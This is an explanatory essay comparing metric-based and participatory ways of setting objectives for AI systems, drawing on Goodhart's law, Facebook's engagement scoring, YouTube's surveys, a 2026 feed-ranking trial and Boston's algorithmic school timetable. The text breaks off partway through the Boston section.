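# Metrics or Participation: Who Decides What an AI System Aims At, and How

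## Two ways to decide what an AI system should aim at

Most AI systems work by optimisation. Engineers give the system a way of scoring possible results, and the system searches for results that score well. Somebody therefore has to decide what earns a high score. Companies and public bodies have done this in two broad ways, which many projects combine. Some pick an outcome they can measure and change the system until the measurement improves. Others ask the people the system affects to help set the aim, judge the results and revise the aim when it turns out badly.

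Social media software has to rank posts because there are far more than a user has time to read, and someone must decide what the ranking should favour. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed to a file of weights in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet (a user passing the post on to followers) and 54 times as much as a like. The release left out key parameters, so these figures hold only if the file matched what Twitter was running. The company, now called X, released new code in January 2026. PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) that a model built on the company's Grok technology has replaced the hand-written rules. People still have to decide what such a model should predict, and which predictions should count in a post's favour.

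The objective of a system is the quantity or rule that its makers build or train it to do well on. It is usually a formula that gives every possible result a single number. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), Jonathan Stray, then a researcher at the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that a large platform may contain hundreds of such formulas, with a few high-level goals above them. He also applies the idea of an objective to managers, who set numerical targets for the teams that run these systems.

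Few objectives capture what their makers want. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for an outcome that nobody can measure directly. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list clicks as a proxy for what readers like, test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. They also describe a study in which researchers looked for the items in patients' records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. The records showed who had received a stroke diagnosis, which depends on having insurance, time off work and a doctor who orders the right tests, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use health care a lot.

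Metric-based governance means choosing an outcome measure and changing the system to improve it. Participatory governance means repeatedly involving affected people in setting, judging and revising the system's objective. Affected people are all those whose lives the system changes, including those who never use it. In each round, called a participatory loop, the organisers collect people's input, change the system, show them the result and ask again. For a feed, metric-based governance might mean testing new rankings by how much time users spend on it. Participatory governance might mean showing a panel samples of the feed, changing the ranking in response to their complaints, and bringing them back to review the new version.

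### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary figures that had previously moved steadily with it. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in most cases the relationship broke down once the figure became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975. The common form of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure.

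*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In the paper, *G* is the true goal and *M* is the proxy, and each assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The decision-maker cannot observe *G*, so they keep the states in which *M* exceeds some threshold.

The regressional form requires only noise. If *M* = *G* + noise, selecting for a high *M* means selecting partly for a high *G* and partly for lucky noise. For example, if a score is the sum of skill and luck, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points above average in skill. The earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random person seven feet tall would probably play worse than a shorter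 star. Better measurement shrinks this gap but doesn't close it unless the measure is exact.

In the extremal form, selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that is a good guide to storm damage in ordinary weather may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal form, the decision-maker's intervention breaks the link, as when a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place so many windmills that they change the wind. The adversarial form involves other people with their own aims. In a story from colonial India, which may be legend, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

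Feeds are especially exposed to the adversarial form because some people make a living selling fake clicks, reviews and followers. The damage from all four forms depends on how strongly someone optimizes the proxy, and machine learning optimizes it very strongly.

Goodhart's law also applies to participation. Votes and survey answers are measurements of what people want, and a developer who trains a system to win votes can make them a less reliable measure. In a Partnership on AI blog post, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray concedes that a system optimised for survey responses alone would probably fail in predictable ways.

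### What each approach has in its favour

The first advantage of a metric is that people can test a system against it. An operator can show two versions of a system to two random groups of users and detect small differences in the results. YouTube's engineers looked for changes that added as little as 0.2 percent to watch time. If the metric's definition stays fixed, the operator can also compare one year with the next. Metrics also help auditors. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* recommends them because they let an organisation demonstrate tangible improvement and because an ethical judgement needs a baseline.

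Outsiders can also help expose gaming of a metric by checking it against a second measurement. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen in under four hours. Thomas and Uminsky report that only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they were seen that quickly. Some hospitals had gamed the target by keeping patients waiting in ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds.

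A metric can also cover people who never come to a meeting. Stray mentions a navigation system that sends cars down a formerly quiet street. A traffic count there covers every household on the street, including those that have never heard of the app. But this advantage depends on where the data come from. *Social Data* warns that metrics computed from social media data can lean towards the most active users. A log of clicks contains nothing about people who don't use the service.

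The case for participation begins with legitimacy. An operator who optimises for people's well-being is acting on their behalf, and Stray argues that those people need a say in it. This argument is strongest when people disagree about what a good result would be. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* describes software that writes captions for images. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene. Transgender and non-binary people may object to having software guess their gender. Engineers can measure the software's performance by either standard, but measurement can't settle which group should give way, and averaging the two scores would conceal the conflict.

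Affected people also know things that designers do not. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who saw local shopkeepers overcharging poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education programme, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

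The third argument concerns harms that nobody thought to measure. Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist of the New York Times, has observed that a company cannot know in advance everything its users will experience, and so cannot know which metrics to collect. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that engineers, independent researchers and affected users of a platform that optimises for engagement meet periodically to discuss whom the platform hurts, how to recognise a failure and who is entitled to bring a complaint. The platform is hypothetical, so the proposal still needs a trial.

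However, a participatory process that is open to everyone can still miss people a traffic count would include. Arnstein cites a 1968 staff study of Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, in which some residents were attending three to five meetings a week. Participants came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the young.

### Being informed, being consulted and holding power

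The word "participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet about a plan to having a veto over it. Arnstein, writing about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, ranked types of participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the final result.

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, "nonparticipation", because officials use them to win people's support or to correct their attitudes. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may hear, speak and even advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

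Her examples show how much the levels differ. In her example of informing, from Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives noticed that a plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in the black one. An official answered with a long technical account of land costs, and the residents endorsed the plan, though most of them could not follow his explanation. Consultation has a different weakness. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds above all, but most of the women answered without knowing their options, and might have answered differently if they had known that prepaid health insurance was one.

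Philadelphia's residents went further and rewrote the participation section of the city's grant application. Their organisation obtained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff, and the right to review every plan and negotiate its objections before the plan went to the city council. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced it.

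Arnstein's ladder can also be used to sort what companies offer the users of a feed. Publishing the ranking code informs users, and a satisfaction survey consults them, but neither lets them block a change or insist on one. Consultation can still change the outcome. In the Denver case, which Arnstein counts as consultation, the residents' knowledge changed the programme, although nothing obliged the planners to listen.

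The ladder ranks how much power citizens have, not how good the resulting decisions are. Arnstein called it a simplification, because real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. She also listed objections to community control, including higher cost, lower efficiency, conflict with professional standards and the risk of opportunists taking over. She thought these objections were serious, but countered them with the advocates' complaint that everything else had failed.

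### Combining the two

The two approaches answer partly different needs. Affected people can say what matters and what has gone wrong, and measurements can show whether a change helped. Stray builds a four-step process on this division of labour:

1. Identify the affected community and involve it. The community might be all users, the residents of one city or the workers in one trade. Each definition is a choice about who counts, and Stray wants the organisers to state it before they change anything.
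2. Choose a metric, if possible from an established well-being framework. He suggests that involvement may matter most at this point, because the choice defines the problem.
3. Use the metric to judge the team that runs the system, to modify the algorithm's objective, or both. A team that answers for well-being might replace personalised ranking with a simple chronological list, a change that no adjustment of the formula would produce.
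4. Evaluate the effects on actual people and adapt, which may mean replacing the metric.

He asks for transparency throughout, so that outsiders can take part and hold the company to account. His evidence, from Facebook and YouTube, covers only some of this. Both added survey-based measures to their objectives, but he found no record that either had consulted users about the choice of measure, and no public evaluation of the results. He calls this "algorithmic management, but not yet the algorithmic governance" he has in mind. He also admits that nobody knows how a platform would ask a billion people what to optimise for.

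Stray considers giving each user controls over the system essential, but not enough to avoid the problem. A usable set of controls has to be small, which leaves little room for complicated ideas of well-being, and most people will probably keep the default settings, so someone must still choose good defaults. Even if every user got exactly what they wanted, their choices might add up badly for the community, as in other collective action problems. People with less money or information may be unable to use the best option, and people affected by a system they don't use, such as the household on the newly busy street, have no settings to change. These are good reasons to decide some things collectively, but weaker grounds for insisting on a well-being metric, since a community could equally settle on a rule or a ban, or, as in Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements, on recommendations to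 government.

Thomas and Uminsky start from the failures of metrics and arrive at a similar mixture. They proposed three remedies in their 2020 preprint and four in the version published in 2022, which recommends that organisations use a slate of metrics, submit their algorithms to external audits, combine numbers with qualitative accounts, and involve a range of stakeholders, including those the system affects most.

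The slate is partly a defence against gaming, because several measures are harder to manipulate at once. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and contribution to the community. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining the measures into one score, so somebody still has to weigh them against each other. Audits bring in people from outside the company, and qualitative accounts can reveal experiences that the existing metrics miss. Thomas and Uminsky also want stakeholders involved when the metrics are first developed, well before anyone reviews the finished system.

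The case studies behind these proposals document the harm that metrics do far more thoroughly than they document whether the remedies work. Thomas and Uminsky do not report, for instance, whether gaming at Clifford Chance declined. The fourth remedy also does not specify how much power stakeholders should have. A company could follow it by interviewing a few stakeholders or by giving them a veto, which Arnstein would have put on different parts of her ladder.

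## Facebook's score for meaningful interactions, and a later test of other rankings

In January 2018 Facebook announced a new ranking for its News Feed, the personalised list of posts where users spend most of their time on the platform. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve people's well-being. A ranking system cannot measure well-being directly, so the company used a series of proxies. It started with a research finding about which kinds of use make people feel better, then used a survey about meaningful interactions, and finally a formula that awarded points for comments, shares and likes.

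### From well-being to points

Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the finding in *Hard Questions* a month before the change. They argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. People who mostly scroll and read tend to feel worse afterwards, while people who exchange messages and comments with friends tend to feel better. In one experiment they cite, University of Michigan students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those assigned to post and talk to friends there. In Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support.

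These results support a fairly narrow claim. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the benefit came from one-to-one contact, especially between close friends, and not from broadcasting status updates. A UC San Diego and Yale study linked liking twice as many posts as average with worse mental health, for reasons that remain unclear. None of the research that Ginsberg and Burke describe tested a feed that prompts people to comment more. Someone may feel better after writing to a close friend but not after arguing with strangers under a news story.

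Zuckerberg then changed his product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Stray reconstructed the change from public statements and found the most detailed explanation in the transcript of a 2018 call with investors. For years Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on the platform or off it. The company would now measure how many interactions people reported as meaningful. Stray considers this a narrow part of well-being, and Facebook's public statements gave no sign that the company had measured the rest.

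A panel of a few thousand people cannot rank every post for every user, so Facebook also needed predictions. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, described the plan in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would rank posts higher if it predicted that a user might want to discuss them with friends, and it would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. He promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. But he was already treating a large number of interactions as a sign that they were worth having. His first example of public posts that would do well was live video, which gets six times as many interactions on average as regular video.

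Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, revealed from internal documents how many points Facebook gave each kind of interaction. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction (one of the emoji faces, such as the angry one), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

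Leaving the multipliers aside, a friendly post about a new baby with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would score 100 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 160. A divisive post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would score 10 × 1 + 20 × 30 = 610. The baby post would need 450 more likes to match it. These points don't depend on what the comments say, so 20 insulting comments can add as many points as 20 congratulatory ones.

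Hagey and Horwitz do not explain how Facebook's staff chose these numbers, or how the points related to the survey. Gizmodo's list of leaked documents includes one on checking changes to the metric against a survey about individual comments, so the company seems to have kept some connection between the two. The list also includes plans to change the metric in 2020. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the models behind the feed and their inputs change frequently, so the 2018 points are not a reliable description of Facebook today.

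### The business reason

Facebook also had a commercial reason to want more comments. Comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, for CNN Business, reported that the company quickly drew up the new metric that December. Hagey and Horwitz found that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and said people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

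In public, Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and told users he expected them to spend less time on the site, which they did. But in internal tests in August 2018, the company found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Zuckerberg may well have believed in both purposes. But a company worried about comments will see a metric built on comments as a success, whether or not anyone feels better.

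### What Facebook's staff found

The change had some of the effects its designers wanted. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers noticed a different problem. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had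 a business interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

Political parties gave similar accounts. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that the social media team of one Polish party had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, and explicitly attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

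The Polish team knew why it had changed its posts, so its testimony is better evidence of cause than a coincidence in time would be. But the 80 percent is the team's own estimate, and a party that has turned nasty has an obvious interest in blaming Facebook. The user surveys are weaker evidence of cause, because users reported liking their feeds less but could not tell whether the ranking, the news or their friends had changed.

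Figures from outside the company have the same weakness. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 percent in fifteen months, but it began counting after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed. Nieman Lab reported in *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019), using data from the tracking company NewsWhip, that engagement with news on Facebook was 50 percent higher in early 2019 than in 2018, and that "angry" was the leading reaction to political stories. It cautioned that the same content might have risen even if the algorithm had not promoted it.

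The better causal evidence concerns a part of the formula called "downstream MSI" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions). Facebook's system estimated how likely people were to comment on a post or reshare it as it passed from user to user, and ranked posts higher if they seemed likely to spread. Staff had found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. When they tested feeds that gave this component less weight on civic and health topics, false content spread less. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect or the design of the tests, but an experiment that changes one component can show what that component does. The tests support a claim about the spread of false posts, but they don't establish that the 2018 change made users angrier or harmed their well-being.

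### The fixes Facebook resisted

Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health content in the spring of 2020, and also made changes in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed going further. Her notes of the meeting record that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

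The company defended the measure even after its own staff had reported that it was going wrong, which goes beyond Goodhart's law. Zuckerberg had introduced meaningful social interactions as a way to improve well-being, but two years later the risk of reducing them was a reason to leave a known source of false content in place.

Facebook partly relented in August 2021, when it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. He also said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the abuse. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions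 and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Stone's point is correct, but it doesn't contradict the smaller claim that Facebook's data scientists had made. They wrote that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news. That can be true even if most of the division in society has other causes.

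People outside Facebook tried to influence the ranking, but they had very unequal means of doing so. Peretti could email a senior official. Leading Republicans, including Kevin McCarthy, then the House majority leader, met executives in June 2018 to complain. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, said "healthy" was a cover word for suppressing conservative and Trump videos. Ordinary users answered surveys, which Arnstein would class as consultation.

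### YouTube's surveys

YouTube also changed its objective, over a longer period. In 2011 an engineering executive, Cristos Goodrow, urged his colleagues to stop optimising for the number of views and instead maximise watch time, the total time people spend watching. He reasoned that a viewer who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than one who watches all of a one-minute video. This treats time as a proxy for happiness. Stray counters with research on television, which found that people with limited self-control watch more than they themselves think is good for them.

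YouTube's managers did not always follow the watch-time metric. They stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks later, watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent, a large drop for engineers who worked for gains of 0.2 percent. A company judging by watch time alone would have dropped the policy then, but the managers kept it, and within three months watch time had recovered and risen. Goodrow attributes this to viewers looking for more satisfying videos.

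In 2015 YouTube began adding measures of satisfaction. It asked users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, because it had learned that people can watch for longer without having a good experience. A 2019 paper by YouTube's engineers describes a ranking system with objectives for both engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. YouTube spoke of satisfaction and responsibility but, unlike Facebook, did not claim to be improving well-being. Stray wanted it to explain which parts of well-being it cared about and why satisfaction was a good proxy for them.

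Surveys probably improved both companies' measures, but the companies still decided what to ask. A user can tell YouTube that a recommendation was disappointing, but has no way to propose that the system take into account sleep or a video's effects on people who never watch it. Stray found no record of either company consulting users about this choice, but allowed that unreported research may have taken place.

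Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, found the same pattern across other recommendation systems. Designers notice a problem such as clickbait, train a model to recognise it from examples that people have labelled, and adjust the ranking. This has worked for a variety of problems, but it starts only after a designer notices one, so the problems that designers and their friends encounter are more likely to be fixed.

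### A trial of five other rankings

In March 2026 a large academic team led by Jonathan Stray, by then at UC Berkeley, published the kind of test that Facebook had not made public. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 American adults during and after the 2024 presidential election. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts of a feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The team randomly assigned people to one of five new rankings or to a control group, whose posts passed through the same server unaltered and with the same delay. The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance.

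The researchers called the rankings "prosocial" because the rankings were meant to improve relations between groups. Three came from a competition judged by academic experts. The researchers chose the other two, which used classifiers built by Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund those parts of the trial.

The Jigsaw rankings differ from Facebook's formula in an important way. Facebook gave points for how people responded to a post, whereas these rankings score what the post says. *Uprank Bridging* averages six qualities that a language model looks for in the text: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A second version, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, also subtracts points for hostile qualities:

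score = *B* − ½*P* − ½*T*

*B* is the average of the six constructive qualities. *P* combines fearmongering, stereotyping and a third item that averages scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. *T* averages toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. Under this formula, an insult lowers a comment's position no matter how many replies the comment attracts.

Such classifiers are still proxies and can fail. The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped that plan when they realised that their nuance classifier was mostly detecting long comments.

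The remaining rankings changed which posts people saw. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted party stereotypes, such as one reporting that Texas produced more solar energy than California. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests. *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model guessed the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find valuable. Community Notes on X uses ratings from actual people instead. The team did not systematically check the model's guesses.

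### What the new rankings changed

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The researchers combined a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. Across all five rankings, the combined index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ from one another, so this is a very small change. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's growth in the United States, which has been roughly 0.6 degrees a year for four decades.

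People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. The index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The results varied between rankings:

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
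|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

Polarization and experience are measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty if the ranking had no effect. The trial was too small to establish which ranking reduced polarization most.

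The paper's title refers to lower polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but the polarization result is less secure than that might suggest. The thermometer result on its own misses the usual one-in-twenty standard. The combined index meets it, with a probability of about 0.02 going by the reported estimate and margin of error. But the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, which gives a fair chance of one false alarm, and a strict correction would require a probability below 0.005. The fall in polarization would not meet that stricter standard, though the decline in reported experience would. In favour of the polarization finding, all five estimates point the same way, and two earlier experiments found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 degrees.

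The effects on time spent were also mixed. The paper gives overall effects of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.2 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These figures almost exactly match those for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, although they are supposed to cover all five rankings. For X, a simple average of the five separate estimates would be about +0.13. The overall figures may contain an error, so the separate estimates are safer to use.

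Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the desktop browser and three on X, so even small changes in minutes were large in percentage terms. Under *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, time spent fell by nearly 7 percent on Facebook and rose by about 16 percent on X. A company whose engineers work for gains of 0.2 percent would notice either change. The researchers don't know why X differed. They reasonably conclude that nobody should assume every platform has already made all the changes that would benefit both society and its business.

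The trial showed no effect on well-being, the goal Facebook had started with. Participants answered five questions from a World Health Organization questionnaire, about things such as feeling cheerful and waking up rested. The average difference was 0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction unlikely. The researchers also found no overall effect on empathy between parties, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and even *Add News* did not make people better informed. General trust in other people rose a little.

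### How far the results reach

The team recruited participants by contacting more than 250,000 people through market research firms. Participants had to use Chrome on a computer for at least 30 percent of their social media use. The sample leaned towards Democrats (62 percent), and 43 percent had a college degree. It does not represent all American users, and is even less representative of users in Poland or Myanmar.

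Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Everyone saw their ordinary feed for at least two weeks after signing up, so the new rankings cannot have caused people to leave in the first days. The treatment and control groups later completed surveys at almost identical rates, which makes the comparison between them more credible. But if people who stay in a study for months react differently from those who leave, the results describe only those who stayed.

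The effect may depend on X. The researchers found no significant fall in polarization among participants who had not used X in the weeks before the trial, but that group was smaller, so the estimate is less precise.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because they could not alter feeds on phones and because publishers would have a reason to write more constructively. The first reason is a good one, but publishers' responses are harder to predict. Facebook's 2018 change did much of its reported damage after parties and publishers learned what the formula rewarded, and no party will rewrite its posts for the 9,386 people in a trial. If a whole platform ranked posts by compassion and personal stories, some writers would become more compassionate, and others would learn to attach a touching story to an attack. A trial that changes feeds for scattered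 individuals cannot show how many writers would respond in each way.

Earlier experiments also show why these guesses need testing. Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer posts from like-minded sources, and none of these reduced polarization. Limiting reshares did not measurably change how people felt about the other party, though it seemed the natural remedy for what Facebook's staff had found. It may still slow the spread of false posts.

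### Trading one outcome against another

A trial like this can rule out some options. On these estimates, *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization by nearly the same amount, but people reported a clearly worse experience only with *Add News*. A designer who cared only about those two outcomes would choose the Jigsaw ranking, but could easily have chosen *Add News* without the trial.

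Measurement helps less when one outcome improves and another gets worse. *Add News* lowered polarization by 0.044 and worsened reported experience by 0.068. If it were the only alternative to the existing feed, and a reduction in polarization were worth *w* times as much as an equal improvement in experience, the change would be worth making only if 0.044*w* were greater than 0.068, or *w* above about 1.5. A bigger trial would estimate both effects more precisely, but no trial of this kind measures *w*, because *w* is a judgment about how much people should put up with for the sake of a less hostile politics.

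Somebody always chooses how much weight each goal gets, even if they never write it down. When Zuckerberg said he would accept no material loss of meaningful social interactions in return for less false content, he gave reducing false content a very low weight.

It also matters who is made worse off. In the trial, reported experience declined by about 0.05 standard deviations among Democrats, with little sign of a decline among everyone else. The pattern was reversed for news knowledge, where the overall effect was close to zero but participants who were not Democrats did worse by about 0.15. The researchers compared many subgroups, so these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the averages hide a question of fairness between two political groups, each of which might reasonably object to the other settling it. Whether the main result is an improvement is also a matter of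 judgement, since the gap seems to have narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

Stray had argued in 2020 that a company cannot know how to make such trade-offs without engaging the community. Researchers could learn part of what they need from another survey, by asking people how much annoyance they would accept for a given fall in polarization. They would still have to decide whose answers count and how to combine them, and most people would be answering about an effect they had never knowingly experienced. A participatory loop could help with this lack of experience, because people would use a ranking for a while, learn what it had done, and then judge it.

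The trial did not include such a loop. Experts chose the rankings and the researchers chose the outcomes. Stray wrote in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge post announcing the results, that the team "didn't really have a user testing cycle" for its rankings. He gave this as one possible reason why people's experience got worse. The other possibility he gave is that news about the opposing side is simply depressing, in which case more testing might not improve people's experience.

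Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related services choose prosocial feeds or create their own. Like other individual controls, this gives no say to other people affected by a user's choice, such as those the user argues with or votes alongside.

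## Boston's school timetable: an optimised plan that families rejected

On 7 December 2017 Boston's public schools told families that most schools would start at a different time the following autumn. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had computed the timetable to meet goals that the district drew up after a year of surveys and meetings. Families protested, and on 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan. Unlike the organisers of the ranking trial, who chose its outcomes themselves, Boston had asked people what they wanted before it optimised anything.

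### Why buses and start times depend on each other

One bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start an hour apart, but the district would need three buses if all three started at 8:30. Starting a high school later therefore tends to push another school into an early slot or cost more money. Transport already took more than a tenth of Boston's $1 billion school budget.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the MIT team's own account, traces the old timetable to 1990, when the district assigned each school to start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. The district said the times would rotate every five years but never enforced the rotation. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to lost sleep and depression in teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Poorer teenagers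 were more likely to start before 7:30, and young children in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later.

The MIT team took on the problem through an open competition, which law professor Ellen Goodman describes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The team's winning program assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into trips, and draws up several alternative sets of trips for each school. It then picks the combination that lets the district reuse the most buses. With the old start times, the district could run 530 buses instead of 650. If the program also chose the start times, 450 would be enough.

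### Turning several aims into one number

To compare timetables, the program needs a single score for each. Bertsimas and colleagues give each aim a penalty and add the penalties together:

total cost = *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*C*ₙ

Each *C* measures how badly a timetable does on one aim, such as keeping teenagers out of early slots. Each *w* is a weight that policymakers choose. To search for the lowest total, the program picks one or more schools at random and finds their best times while keeping every other school's time fixed. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

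The bus cost in this sum is a proxy, because nobody could work out full routes for every possible timetable. The program scores pairs of bus trips, giving the highest score when a bus can begin the second trip as soon as it finishes the first. When the researchers used this measure alone, it left too few schools in the early and late slots, which increased the number of buses, so they added a term that rewards spreading schools across the morning. They could correct this small case of Goodhart's law because they could count the buses.

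The sum can also include a fairness term. One version squares the difference between the average penalties of two groups of schools, so a timetable scores worse as the gap grows. But this term is zero when both groups do equally badly.

The district chose four aims: more high school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and savings on transport that could be spent in classrooms. It wanted to pursue them all fairly. The MIT team's list of possible aims also included a penalty for moving a school away from its current time. In the first part of her essay for The Regulatory Review, Goodman reports that administrators had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but preferred other goals.

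That choice mattered a great deal. Suppose moving a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 would improve the total by 10 points, through cheaper buses and earlier finishes. The program makes the move if change carries no penalty, and keeps the 9:30 start if the penalty is 12 points.

The aims also barely addressed how far a school's hours should shift. A child whose school day ended at 3:55 instead of 4:10 counted as a success, and so did one whose day ended at 1:15. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018) points out that the researchers could have added limits to prevent very early finishes.

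### What the district asked families

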